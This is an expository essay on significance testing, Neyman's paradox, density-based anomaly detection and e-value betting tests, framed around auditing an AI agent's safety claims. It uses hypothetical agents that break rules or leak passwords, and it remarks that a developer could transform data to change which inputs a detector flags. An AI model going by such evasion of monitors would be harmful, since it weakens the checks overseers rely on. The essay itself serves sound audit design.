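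The statistician David Cox, whom the chapter quotes, asked whether it is sensible to find evidence against a hypothesis solely because something improbable has occurred. He thought a tester would have to go by probability alone if the labels on the possible results were totally arbitrary and the tester knew nothing else, but that such cases were quite exceptional. The labels on the office agent's four outcomes aren't arbitrary, because its reviewer knows that "rule broken" describes something bad. Cox and Mayo later defined a significance test as a test of whether data conform to a hypothesis "in some respect to be specified". The tester has to choose that respect, because the null hypothesis supplies only the probabilities.

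Fisher also denied that a single significant result was enough. In a passage quoted in Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, he asked for an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result. This demand helps rescue his disjunction, because repetition can make a vague catch-all definite. Suppose the auditor with the 0.9 prior thinks that, if the claim is false, there is a 1 in 200 chance of a fault that makes every run finish by breaking a rule, and that without this fault no run will. Then q is 0.005, and one rule-breaking finish leaves the claim's probability at 0.95. A second lowers it to 0.15, and a third to 0.002. The auditor only had to reserve a little probability for this fault, without having to predict it. Real faults are less regular, but a catch-all that reserves some weight for faults that often reproduce the result will behave in much the same way.

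### Checking a model before anyone can replace it

Gelman is a Bayesian, but unlike many other Bayesians, he joins Shalizi in defending pure significance tests. They quote Mark Schervish, a Bayesian who wrote that such tests have no role in the Bayesian framework. Schervish argued that if the statistician's list already contains every hypothesis worth entertaining, rejecting the whole list means giving up on probability models altogether. If it doesn't, he argued, the statistician should add the missing hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi reply that this advice is unhelpful because nobody can ever make the list complete.

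Their own practice follows a line of statisticians that includes George Box, whose 1980 work they cite as a model for checking Bayesian models against data. The statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate many new datasets of the same size and shape as the real one, and looks for respects in which the real one stands out. In symbols, if T is the test statistic, y the real data and yʳᵉᵖ a simulated dataset, the p-value is

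Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) > T(y) | y),

where the probability averages over everything that the model leaves uncertain after fitting.

Suppose an agent does 30 tasks a week for ten weeks and fails six times, all in the same week. Six failures in 300 runs are too few to reject the claim that the failure rate is at most 1% at the 0.05 level. But that test assumes that every run has the same chance of failure, whatever happened in the others. To check this assumption, the auditor updates a flat prior on the failure rate with the log, draws a rate from the posterior, simulates ten weeks at that rate, and repeats the draw and simulation many times. About 2 simulated logs in 1,000 contain a week with six or more failures. This gives the auditor good reason to distrust the assumption, even without knowing whether a software update, an unusual customer or a careless reviewer caused the failures.

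Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research with Gary King on the redrawing of American electoral districts. Gelman and King began with a standard model, in which redistricting shifts a state's partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the model didn't fit, because past bias predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They did not build a model in which the effect could vary until they had seen this misfit. In the new model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, not to help either party.

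By the start of the twentieth century, Gelman and Shalizi write, Newtonian physics faced so many anomalies, including the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, that something was clearly wrong with it, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. If physicists could reject a theory only once they had a better one, they would have had to treat Newton's as sound. Some statisticians think the simulation checks have too little power to be useful, but Gelman and Shalizi observe that everyone in that debate wants to be able to reject a model without a specific alternative.

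### Whether the tests have a rival after all

A follower of Sober can reply that all of these tests relied on some rival. The auditor counted failures per week because failures sometimes cluster, and probably would not have counted failures on tasks with prime reference numbers. The graph of the electoral data showed which way the model was wrong. Gelman and Shalizi more or less concede the point when they recommend choosing a test statistic sensitive to errors that would undermine the inferences one cares about. Even the ten rule-breaking runs look bad for the stalling hypothesis largely because we can easily imagine an agent that breaks rules all the time.

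Egon Pearson's original complaint about Fisher's tests was similar. According to Mayo (1992), he insisted on alternatives because a single hypothesis allowed too many tests and made the choice between them too arbitrary. But he and Neyman sometimes asked only for a conceivable alternative. In a passage that *A New Start* quotes, they denied that the rarity of a sample could justify rejection "if there were no other more probable hypothesis conceivable". Their own lemma requires much more, namely an alternative that assigns a probability to every result.

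Defenders of pure tests can accept that a sensible test statistic comes with a vague alternative, such as "failures may cluster". They can also accept that a mathematician could work backwards from a rejection region to an implied alternative, the precise rival against which that region would be the best choice. Accepting both still doesn't give the auditor a likelihood ratio to believe in. "Failures may cluster" covers software updates, unusual customers and careless reviewers, and it doesn't specify the probability of six failures in a week under any of them.

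The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Sober's examples show that low probability alone isn't evidence, and the coin test that rejects on 500 heads supports this point. But his examples don't show that a tester needs a fully specified rival. A vague rival can justify looking at one feature of the data rather than another. Whether it can also justify rejecting the claim depends on what the tester means to do by rejecting it.

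### Believing, searching and relying

When auditors reject a safety claim, they may come to believe it is false, start looking for a better account of the system, or stop relying on the claim. People on both sides of the dispute use "reject" for all three.

Believing the claim false does require a rival, though the rival need not be precise. In the example with the 0.9 prior, the posterior falls below one half only if q is above 0.09. An auditor who is sure that q is above 0.09 can disbelieve the claim without knowing whether q is 0.2 or 0.8. But the auditor does need some view about q, and Hacking, Royall and Sober are right on this point.

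Believing a particular replacement takes still more evidence. Sober (2012), in *Conclusion*, calls it lazy to support a hypothesis by refuting one competitor and declaring the hypothesis the only one left. In the earlier paper, he was criticizing the intelligent design movement, whose members argued that evolution makes complex organs improbable but never worked out how probable a designer would make them. Mayo defends significance tests but agrees with him on this point, because a low p-value against the null doesn't control the risk of error in a further claim about what caused the result. An auditor who finds a cluster of leaks has a reason to doubt the developer's failure rate, but would need different evidence to conclude that the agent was hiding bad aims.

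An auditor can look for a better account without starting from a rival, because the search is meant to find one. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, describes model checking as a way to explore how a model differs from the data, not as a procedure for rejecting true models at some fixed rate. He assumes that the model is wrong. That assumption suits the developer's four exact probabilities, which are surely wrong in some decimal place, better than it suits "at most 1%", which could well be true. The search takes little effort, and the first explanations to check are usually mundane. In a 1928 paper quoted by Mayo (1992), Neyman and Pearson advised readers to make sure that an apparent departure from the hypothesis wasn't an error of observation or record. With six failures in one week, the auditor should read those six logs before theorising about the agent.

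Ceasing to rely on the claim is an action, and it need not match what people believe. Engineers still use Newton's physics although they know that it is false, and a company may sensibly suspend an agent that is probably fine if a bad one would do severe harm. For Neyman, accepting a hypothesis in any test meant only deciding to take one action rather than another. A company could adopt the rule that it will run the agent only while certain tests do not reject the safety claim, and hand the work back to staff otherwise. If the tests have a combined level of 0.01, a system that satisfies the claim will be wrongly suspended in at most one audit in a hundred on average, and the company needs only the null hypothesis to calculate this.

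However, a lottery that suspended the agent with probability 0.01 would offer the same guarantee without testing safety. The company also needs some reason to expect suspensions more often when the agent is unsafe. That reason can be as vague as "unsafe agents break rules more often". This doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, but it is enough to prefer a test that rejects the safety claim when the agent breaks rules to the lottery, or to a test that rejects the claim when the agent leaves work unfinished. The company still can't infer how often the test would catch an unsafe agent, because that depends on the fault.

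## Choosing the rejection region from the claim alone

Some testers don't want to assume even that unsafe agents break rules more often, because a fault could show up in some other way. They might hope to derive the rejection region from the claim alone. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) describes Fisher's single-hypothesis significance test as the simplest and oldest formal model of testing. Fisher wrote that experiments exist only "to give the facts a chance of disproving the null hypothesis". But the tester still needs a rule for turning the hypothesis's probabilities into a rejection region.

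### Tails and improbable results

One rule uses tail areas. The tester ranks the possible results by a test statistic and rejects the claim if the result falls in the tail at one end of the ranking, or in a tail at either end. The tails are as large as they can be without their total probability under the claim exceeding the level. If the claimed failure rate is 1% and the level is 0.05, a tester using only the upper tail rejects the claim after seven or more failures in 299 runs.

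Another rule is to ignore the ranking and add the least probable results to the rejection region until adding another would bring its total probability above the level. This rule gave the rejection region {2, 3} for the office agent. If a measurement can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact value has probability zero, so the tester instead adds the values with the lowest probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale.

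The two rules can disagree even about a simple count. Suppose the developer claims that the failure rate is exactly 1%, and the tester chooses a level of 0.10 for 299 runs. The upper tail is now six or more failures, with a combined probability of 0.082. The low-probability rule also includes seven or more failures, which have a combined probability of 0.032. But the next least probable result is zero failures, at 0.0495, just below the 0.0496 for six. Adding zero brings the total to 0.082, and adding six as well would exceed 0.10. A tester who follows this rule therefore rejects the claim after zero failures and keeps it after six. Zero failures are mild evidence that the true rate is below 1%, but no customer would withdraw the agent because of them.

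In *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, the philosopher Donald Gillies (1971) took up a problem that Popper had left open and sought a rule for when scientists should treat a probability statement as falsified. He proposed neglecting small probabilities under certain circumstances. Every detailed log is improbable, so the rule must restrict which small probabilities can be neglected. It must at least require that the rejection region have a small total probability and that each result in the region be much less probable than the most probable result outside it. If a claim makes 1,000 results equally probable, any 50 of them have a total probability of 0.05, but none is less probable than the others, so no single observation could falsify the claim.

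These conditions prevent some silly rejections, but not the peculiar one in the office-agent example. Outcomes 2 and 3 together have probability 0.01, and outcome 1 is 196 times as probable as either of them. Gillies was still unwilling to repair such tests by adding alternatives, as Neyman and Pearson did. According to Genin's *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Gillies objected that their method artificially restricts the set of alternatives.

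### Neyman's paradox

Neyman had pointed out in lectures published in 1952 that density depends on the scale of measurement, so a tester can change which results have low density just by changing the scale.

Suppose a monitoring program gives each of the agent's runs a score x between 0 and 1, and the developer claims that the scores have density 2x. Under this claim, a score below x has probability x². The density is lowest near 0, and a score below 0.224 has probability 0.05, so the low-density rule rejects the claim if a run scores below 0.224.

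Now suppose a colleague stores the square of each score. This loses no information, because anyone can take the square root. But if the claim is true, the squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no result has a lower density than any other. Another colleague stores w = 1 − √(1 − x²), which also runs from 0 to 1 and keeps the scores in the same order. The density of w is 2(1 − w), which is lowest at the top of the scale, so the lowest-density 5% is now the runs with original scores above 0.975.

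| Scale on which the program stores the score | Average density for x below 0.1 | Average density for x above 0.9 | Lowest-density 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 1.9 | x below 0.224 |
| x² | 1.0 | 1.0 | No result stands out |
| 1 − √(1 − x²) | 2.0 | 0.44 | x above 0.975 |

The probabilities in this example are the same on every scale. Scores below 0.1 on the original scale have a total probability of 0.01, but they occupy a length of 0.1 on that scale, 0.01 on the squared scale and about 0.005 on the last one. Dividing the same probability by a shorter length gives a higher density.

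An auditor can make any part of the scale look suspicious in this way. Suppose twenty auditors divide the squared scale into strips of length 0.05 and take one strip each. Each auditor stretches their strip to ten times its length, which makes it the least dense part of their scale, and rejects the claim if the score falls there. Each test has a level of 0.05, but every score falls in one strip, so exactly one auditor rejects the claim and nineteen keep it, whether the claim is true or false.

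An auditor who chose the scale after seeing the score could therefore get either verdict. Choosing the scale in advance prevents this and keeps the probability of wrongly rejecting the claim at 0.05, but it doesn't determine which scale to use.

Redhead (1974), in *On Neyman's Paradox and the Theory of Statistical Tests*, stated the objection that competing conventions may give conflicting verdicts on every sample. Redhead also remarked that "Popper demands in science refutability, not refutation", which inspired Genin's definition of a falsifiable hypothesis. The definition is useful to a philosopher who wants to know whether the developer's claim is scientific, but it is less help to an auditor who has one log and must decide today.

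Spielman (1974) concluded in *The Logic of Tests of Significance* that Fisherian reasoning is far more cogent than Fisher's critics had realised, but not strong enough to support the inferences people draw with it. Neyman's paradox exposes one weakness. The reasoning starts from a result in the rejection region, but the claim alone doesn't determine where that region is.

### Albert's reply

The economist Max Albert argued in 2002 that the paradox does not rule out statistical falsification. According to Genin, Albert's solution is to drop the false assumption that observed variables are continuous.

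The argument seems to be that every instrument has limited precision, so it can produce only a finite number of different readings. Each reading has a probability under the hypothesis, so the tester no longer needs densities. Changing the scale relabels the readings but doesn't change their probabilities. The least probable readings are therefore the same on every scale, and nobody can undo a falsification by squaring the measured quantity.

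To test this, suppose the monitoring program rounds each score down to one decimal place. The ten possible readings, from 0.0 to 0.9, have probabilities 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. At level 0.05, the low-probability rule rejects on 0.0 and 0.1, which have a total probability of 0.04. Squaring the ten labels leaves this region unchanged, so Albert is right about relabelling.

But the paradox returns, because the rejection region depends on which quantity the program rounds. If the program calculates w and rounds that down to one decimal place, the ten readings have the same ten probabilities in reverse order. The rule then rejects on the two highest readings, which correspond to original scores above about 0.98. If the program rounds the squares, each reading has probability 0.10 and the rule never rejects at level 0.05.

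Someone defending Albert could say that rounding is a physical fact about the instrument, whereas a scale is only notation. Measurements with instruments that round differently are different experiments, so it isn't paradoxical that their rejection regions differ. This seems right, and it answers the objection that falsification depends on notation. But an auditor often designs the instrument, and this defense gives no reason to choose one design over another.

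The same problem arises for the office agent, even though its data are discrete from the start, with only four outcomes. Suppose the reviewer switches to a more detailed form that divides outcome 4, finishing by breaking a rule, into four equally probable kinds of violation. Each has a probability of 0.0025 under the claim, half that of outcome 2 or outcome 3. The four kinds of violation are now the least probable results, so the rejection region at level 0.01 changes from {2, 3} to {4}. The new region is better, but only because the reviewer happened to want more detail about violations. More detail about unfinished jobs would have left the region at {2, 3}.

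Genin doesn't adopt Albert's solution, because scientists commonly state their problems with continuous variables. He keeps part of the idea by limiting tests to rejection regions that can be used with an instrument of limited precision. His slides for *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* define these as regions whose boundary has probability zero under every hypothesis under consideration. With a sufficiently precise instrument, we can then almost always determine which side of the boundary a result is on. "Below 0.224" and "above 0.975" both meet this requirement, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

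### Density in learned anomaly detectors

Engineers who build anomaly detectors face Neyman's paradox. An anomaly detector flags inputs that look unlike a learned system's training data. For example, it can allow a medical image classifier to pass an unfamiliar scan to a doctor. Nobody can list all the anomalies in advance, so a common approach is to train a second model on ordinary inputs, use it to estimate the density of each new input, and flag those with low density. This is the low-density rule with a learned null distribution.

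Flagging inputs as outliers when a density model assigns them low density often works badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, have failed to recognise pictures of house numbers as outliers. Some researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates, and others blamed the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that the problem would remain even if the model's densities were exact, and even in low dimensions.

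They begin with a principle. Given unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, the verdict on an input shouldn't change when someone re-describes all inputs by a continuous, reversible transformation. A photograph stays just as ordinary or strange if we store its colours in a different system of coordinates. Density-based methods violate this principle because of the change-of-variables formula. If z = f(x) is the new description of a single number x, the formula is

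density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. For f(x) = x² and density 2x, the stretch is also 2x, and the new density is 1. For inputs made of many numbers, the divisor is the factor by which f expands a small volume around x, which mathematicians calculate as a determinant.

The formula leads to three results, each more damaging than the last for anyone who hopes to read anomalies off densities:

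- **A transformation can make all densities equal.** Replace the first number in each input by the probability of a smaller value, then replace each later number by its probability of being smaller given the numbers before it. Under weak conditions, the transformed inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and every point has density 1. The squared monitoring score is the one-dimensional case.
- **A transformation can give every point almost any density we like.** Choose a continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number. Leave all the coordinates alone except the last, and stretch that one at the rate (density of x) / s(x). Dividing the old density by this stretch leaves exactly s(x). The twenty auditors used a crude version of this construction.
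- **Fixing the overall distribution doesn't help.** Suppose a designer insists that the transformed data follow a familiar bell-shaped distribution in at least two dimensions. For any two points, there is still a transformation that preserves the whole distribution while exchanging their densities. It works by rotating a small region so that the two points change places.

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black shades occupy 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same probability density, about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density-based detector flags the grey pixels and accepts the white ones.

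### Why typicality tests fail too

Some researchers had already noticed that an input can have high density without being ordinary, and proposed a different test. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If that many independent numbers are each drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with average 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. Yet nearly every sample lies at a distance of about 55, the square root of 3,072, from that point, because the region around it has so little volume. An input at that point would therefore be extremely unusual, despite having the highest possible density.

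A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. It averages the logarithm of the density over a group of N inputs and accepts the group if

| H + (1/N) × (sum of the N log densities) | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, which is minus the average log density under the null, and ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. N can be 1 if the tester wants a verdict on a single input.

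This test improves on the low-density rule for the 3,072 numbers, but it still depends on scale because it uses densities. After the transformation that makes every density 1, every log density and the entropy are 0, so the left-hand side is 0 for any inputs and the test accepts everything. For the single monitoring score, a typicality test that flags 5% of runs has the same rejection regions as the low-density rule, below 0.224 on the original scale and above 0.975 on the last one.

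Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely store images in a format designed to fool a detector. But people chose the existing formats for reasons that had nothing to do with anomalies. For instance, manufacturers tuned film and camera sensors to perform well on a standard reference portrait, and the designers of image collections shrink pictures to convenient sizes. The theorems show that an accurate density model doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on such data, though they don't show that it will fail. An auditor therefore needs some further reason to trust the detector. A dishonest developer could also use the constructions in these theorems to change which inputs a detector flags without changing the learned model.

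Text is discrete, so a language model assigns probabilities to it and the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an analogous problem comes from decisions about which texts count as the same, including how software divides text into pieces. Suppose the office agent declines a request in 10% of its replies, using 100 equally common wordings, and leaks a password in 0.5% of its replies, always in the same words. Each wording of the refusal has a probability of 0.1%, so a detector that looks at exact text ranks a refusal as stranger than the leak. If the detector groups replies by meaning, it compares 10% with 0.5% and ranks the leak as stranger.

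### Looking for a better space

If density depends on the description, perhaps engineers need a better description than raw pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this with the image classifier ResNet-18. They trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of the numbers in the classifier's next-to-last layer, which summarise an image just before the classifier labels it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and its predictions can be used to estimate density.

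The table compares the better result from two density scores with the best result from six leading detectors that worked from the same classifier. Each figure is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Better density score | Best of six leading detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
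| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 59.1% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Very different | 71.1% | 93.9% |

So density scoring can work nearly as well as other methods in a learned space, at least for CIFAR-10. It does much worse on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of image. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for so many classes, and one of their checks supports this. A simple bell-shaped model of the same numbers scored 70.9% on similar images and 77.2% on very different ones, better than the diffusion model's densities in both cases. Inaccurate density estimates therefore probably explain part of the poor performance, in addition to any problem with the learned space.

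The experiment doesn't measure how much the change of space helped, because the comparison included no detector that works on raw pixels. Järve and colleagues rely on earlier research for evidence that pixel densities fail. They conclude that the usefulness of density depends on the space, which agrees with Le Lan and Dinh. They also prove that density scoring is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen space, so choosing a space means guessing where those inputs will lie.

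It is reasonable to expect a classifier's internal numbers to be better than pixels, because people labelled the training images and the classifier learned to separate the categories they cared about. But that improvement comes from human judgement about which differences matter, not from the null distribution. Le Lan and Dinh add that a description containing only relevant information can still mislead, because a transformation can stretch relevant features as easily as irrelevant ones.

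### Choosing a scale, or choosing what to count

Low density might reliably indicate a strange outcome if outcomes are measured on the right scale, and dollars seem a promising candidate. Suppose the developer claims that losses from the agent's mistakes average $1,000 and follow an exponential distribution, so density falls steadily as the loss grows. The lowest-density 5% in dollars then consists of losses above about $3,000, which seems a sensible rejection region.

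But economists often use the logarithm of money, so that doubling a loss counts the same whether it starts at $10 or $10,000. On that scale, the lowest-density 5% consists of losses below about $42 and losses above about $4,765. A tester would now reject the claim after a loss of $40, but no longer after a loss of $4,000. Both scales are reasonable, and the developer's claim gives no reason to prefer either. A company could reasonably prefer dollars because it pays its customers in dollars. But that reason is about harm, and a tester who has such a reason can use it to choose the rejection region directly, without looking for low densities.

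Le Lan and Dinh consider dividing the density of each input by its density under a second, background distribution. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For example, if the background distribution of the monitoring scores is uniform over the original scale, the ratio is 2x however the program stores the scores. This removes the paradox, but the tester has to guess how the anomalies are distributed, which brings back an alternative.

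A tester who chooses a statistic for its meaning only has to know which direction is bad. If a larger loss is worse, the tester can reject the claim in the upper tail, when a loss exceeds about $3,000. Taking logarithms keeps the losses in the same order, so the same losses are in the upper tail on the logarithmic scale. Likewise, if a high monitoring score means suspicious behaviour, the tester can reject above 0.975 on all three scales.

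This seems the best of the proposed solutions for most safety claims, since developers and customers usually agree that more harm is worse than less. It is harder to use when there are several kinds of harm. For example, one run may send a single customer's record to an outsider, and another may delete ten internal files. The tester must either decide how many deleted files are as bad as one leaked record or run separate tests and divide the significance level between them. The null distribution doesn't determine either choice. Even a meaningful statistic can miss a fault. If the tester counts only dollars lost, the tests may not detect an agent that misleads customers until a lawsuit causes a financial loss.

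## Choosing the region by betting against the claim

Choosing a rejection region implicitly chooses an alternative, even if the tester doesn't have one in mind, because every region outperforms all others of the same size against some alternative account of the data. Two auditors who disagree about which region to use can therefore compare the corresponding alternatives and ask which one is worth worrying about.

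### Every region is best against something

Take any region R whose probability under the null is α. Write P(x) for the null's probability of result x, and define an alternative Q that scales up the null's probabilities inside R and sets the rest to zero:

Q(x) = P(x) / α if x is in R, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise.

Under Q the result always falls in R, so R has power 1. Any other region of size α leaves out a part of R that has positive probability, so its power is below 1.

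This Q, the null conditioned on R, is an implied alternative of the region. For the office agent, the region {4} implies an agent that always finishes by breaking a rule, and {2, 3} implies one that never finishes and breaks a rule half the time. Even the silly coin test, which rejects "the coin is fair" after exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, has an implied alternative. It is the best test against a forger who shuffles 500 cards marked "heads" with 500 marked "tails" and reads them out.

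A region is therefore justified only if a plausible alternative makes it best. Conditioning on the region often gives an implausible alternative, but others may make the same region best. For example, one test rejects "at most 1%" after seven or more failures in 299 runs. Conditioning gives an agent that fails at least seven times in every batch of 299 runs, and exactly seven times in 65% of batches, which is absurd. But the same region is also best against any fixed failure rate above 1%, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and those alternatives are reasonable.

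The low-probability rule also has an implied alternative, which is the uniform distribution. If every result has the same probability c under the alternative, the likelihood ratio is c / P(x). This is highest where P(x) is lowest, so rejecting on the least probable results is the best policy. For the office agent, the uniform alternative is an agent that produces each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. The region {2, 3} has power 0.5 against this agent, and {4} has only 0.25.

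The same reasoning, applied to anomaly detectors, gives a result that Järve and colleagues proved in 2025. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen space, no other ranking of the inputs has a higher detection rate than density scoring at the same false alarm rate.

This makes Neyman's paradox seem less mysterious, because a distribution that is uniform on one scale isn't uniform on another. When monitoring scores have density 2x, a uniform alternative on the original scale puts 22% of scores below 0.224, while a uniform alternative on the third scale puts 22% of them above 0.975. On the squared scale, the uniform alternative is the claim itself, so no region could do better than any other. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation always makes the unfamiliar inputs uniform, but an engineer would presumably have to know where those inputs lie to find that transformation.

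### A bet in place of a region

A rejection region allows only two verdicts. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes a more flexible test. He treats a developer who claims the probabilities P as someone willing to sell any payoff for its expected value under P. The auditor pays $1 and names a payoff S(x) for each possible result x. The payoffs can't be negative, and their expected value under P must be $1. If the auditor receives $90, the bet has multiplied the money by 90, which is evidence against the claim. The money can be imaginary, but the auditor must declare the bet before seeing the result.

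A rejection region is a bet that pays 1/α if the outcome falls in the region and nothing otherwise. The table compares such a bet on outcome 4 with two other bets.

| Outcome of the run | Probability under the claim | All on outcome 4 | Built on the corner-cutting agent | Payoffs chosen by feel | Alternative implied by the payoffs chosen by feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finished, no rule broken | 0.980 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.49 |
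| 2. Unfinished, no rule broken | 0.005 | $0 | $0.20 | $2 | 0.01 |
| 3. Unfinished, rule broken | 0.005 | $0 | $0.20 | $20 | 0.10 |
| 4. Finished, rule broken | 0.010 | $100 | $90 | $40 | 0.40 |

The last column comes from multiplying each payoff by the claim's probability for that outcome:

Q(x) = S(x) × P(x).

These products are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the expected payoff is $1. So Q is a probability distribution, and the payoff S = Q / P is a likelihood ratio. The auditor who chose payoffs by feel, so that broken rules would pay more than unfinished work, implicitly chose an alternative to P without having one in mind. That alternative is an agent that breaks a rule in half its runs. If the auditor thinks a real fault would be much rarer, the payoffs need changing.

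This seems a good way to work when nobody can define the alternative in advance. An auditor can write down some payoffs, look at the alternative they imply, and revise the payoffs until that alternative resembles a fault worth catching.

An auditor who has a definite rival Q can bet Q / P. Shafer recommends this bet because it maximises the expected logarithm of the payoff if Q is true. An auditor who keeps reinvesting multiplies the payoffs together, so the average logarithm determines how fast the money grows. Maximising the expected payoff instead would be reckless. With a rival failure rate of 5% and 100 runs, it would mean staking everything on 100 failures, the result with the highest likelihood ratio.

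Graded payoffs can also prevent a misleading rejection. In one of Shafer's examples, the null is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the rival has the same standard deviation but mean 37. The observed value is 16.5. An all-or-nothing bet at level 0.05 just succeeds and turns $1 into $20, although 16.5 is closer to the null's mean than to the rival's. The graded bet Q / P turns $1 into 48 cents, which slightly favours the null.

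*There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on Shafer's paper, calls for real examples in which the goals of the study justify the chosen payoff, because uncountably many payoffs are mathematically possible. In a safety audit, the obvious goals are to catch the faults that would do the most harm and those that seem most likely.

### Rejecting when the stake has grown twentyfold

An e-value is the payoff of a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, where the bet's expected payoff is at most $1 if the null is true. According to Vovk's *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (2020), other writers use this name for what Shafer calls a betting score. Because the expected payoff can be less than $1, a single bet can test a claim such as "the failure rate is at most 1%", which includes many possible failure rates.

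To test at level 0.05, the auditor rejects the claim if the bet pays $20 or more. If such payoffs had a probability above 1/20 under the null, they alone would contribute more than $20 × 1/20 = $1 to the expected payoff, which is impossible because the expected payoff under the null is at most $1. This is Markov's inequality, and for a general level α the threshold is 1/α dollars.

Ville's inequality extends this guarantee to an auditor who bets on one run after another, putting the whole stake on each new bet. If the null is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches $20 is still at most 1/20, however often the auditor checks. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the stake reaches $20. Stopping this way cannot turn fair bets into favourable ones, so the expected stake after any fixed number of runs is still at most $1, and Markov's inequality again gives the bound of 1/20.

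Suppose the developer claims that the agent fails on at most 1% of tasks, and the auditor builds a bet on a rate of 5%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. After n independent runs with k failures,

stake = 5ᵏ × (0.95/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

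After 100 runs, 4 failures leave the auditor with about $12 and 5 failures with about $62. An auditor who looks only at the end therefore needs 5 failures to reject the claim. One who checks after every run can reject it sooner, with 2 failures in the first 7 runs, 3 in the first 47 or 4 in the first 87.

Now suppose the auditor bets on a failure rate of 50%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 50, but each clean run roughly halves it. After 100 runs with 5 failures, the stake is about $2 × 10⁻²⁰, whereas the same data multiplied the first bet by 62.

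| Test of "at most 1%" over 100 runs | Probability of rejection at a true rate of 1% | Probability of rejection at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after 4 or more failures, checked at the end | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| Bet built on 5%, checked at the end | 0.0034 | 0.56 |
| Bet built on 5%, checked after every run | 0.020 | 0.69 |
| Bet built on 50%, checked after every run | 0.022 | 0.15 |

Both bets keep the probability of wrongly rejecting the claim below 0.05, because the guarantee depends only on the expected payoff under the null. A poor choice of bet makes the auditor less likely to reject a false claim. Losing the stake isn't evidence for the developer's claim. Shafer says that a low payoff favours the null over the rival hypothesis implied by the bet, and if the auditor chose that rival arbitrarily, the loss is a reason to try a different bet next time.

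Betting has its clearest advantage when an auditor checks the results often. An auditor who calculated an ordinary p-value after every run, and stopped when it fell to 0.05, would have an 11% chance of rejecting a true claim that the rate is 1% within 100 runs. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who keeps checking this way is certain to reject a true null eventually, so they use e-values in their adaptive audits.

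The test is somewhat cautious. With the bet on 5%, the probability of a false rejection within 100 runs is 0.020, well below the permitted 0.05. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact equation for a fixed number of runs, which accounts for such gaps. Under a true rate of 1%, the expected stake is exactly $1. Logs that lead to rejection contribute $0.69 of this, which equals the bet's power against a rate of 5%. The other $0.31 comes from logs on which the stake never reaches $20. The average stake at rejection is about $34, because a failure multiplies the stake by 5 and often takes it well past $20. Dividing 0.69 by 34 gives the false rejection probability of 0.020.

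### Spreading the stake over many bets

An auditor who can't decide between 5% and 50% can put half the stake on each. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) proves that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, since averaging expected payoffs of at most $1 gives at most $1. So is a weighted average. After 5 failures in 100 runs, the split bet is worth about $31, half of what the whole stake on 5% would have been worth, which is still enough to reject the claim.

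The auditor could also spread the stake evenly over all failure rates from 1% to 100%. After 5 failures the stake would be only about $3.40, but after 6 it would be about $22. Spreading the stake lets the auditor react to any higher rate, but in this example it requires one extra failure.

Mixing bets mixes their implied alternatives in the same proportions, so the auditor still has to choose weights, and another auditor may object to them. But a mistake in the weights has a limited effect, because the mixture earns at least w times what a bet with weight w would have earned with the whole stake. Giving the right bet a tenth of the weight it should have had reduces the winnings by at most a factor of 10, and with the bet on 5%, two further failures make up for that.

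The auditor could go further and divide the money among all computable bets. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal weight. One solution is to give a bet weight 2⁻ᵐ if its shortest program is m bits long. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. Simple bets get much larger shares than complicated ones, but every bet gets something. Suppose the auditor starts with $1. If a bet with a 30-bit program multiplies its stake by 2⁴⁰, its share alone is then worth at least 2¹⁰ dollars, or $1,024.

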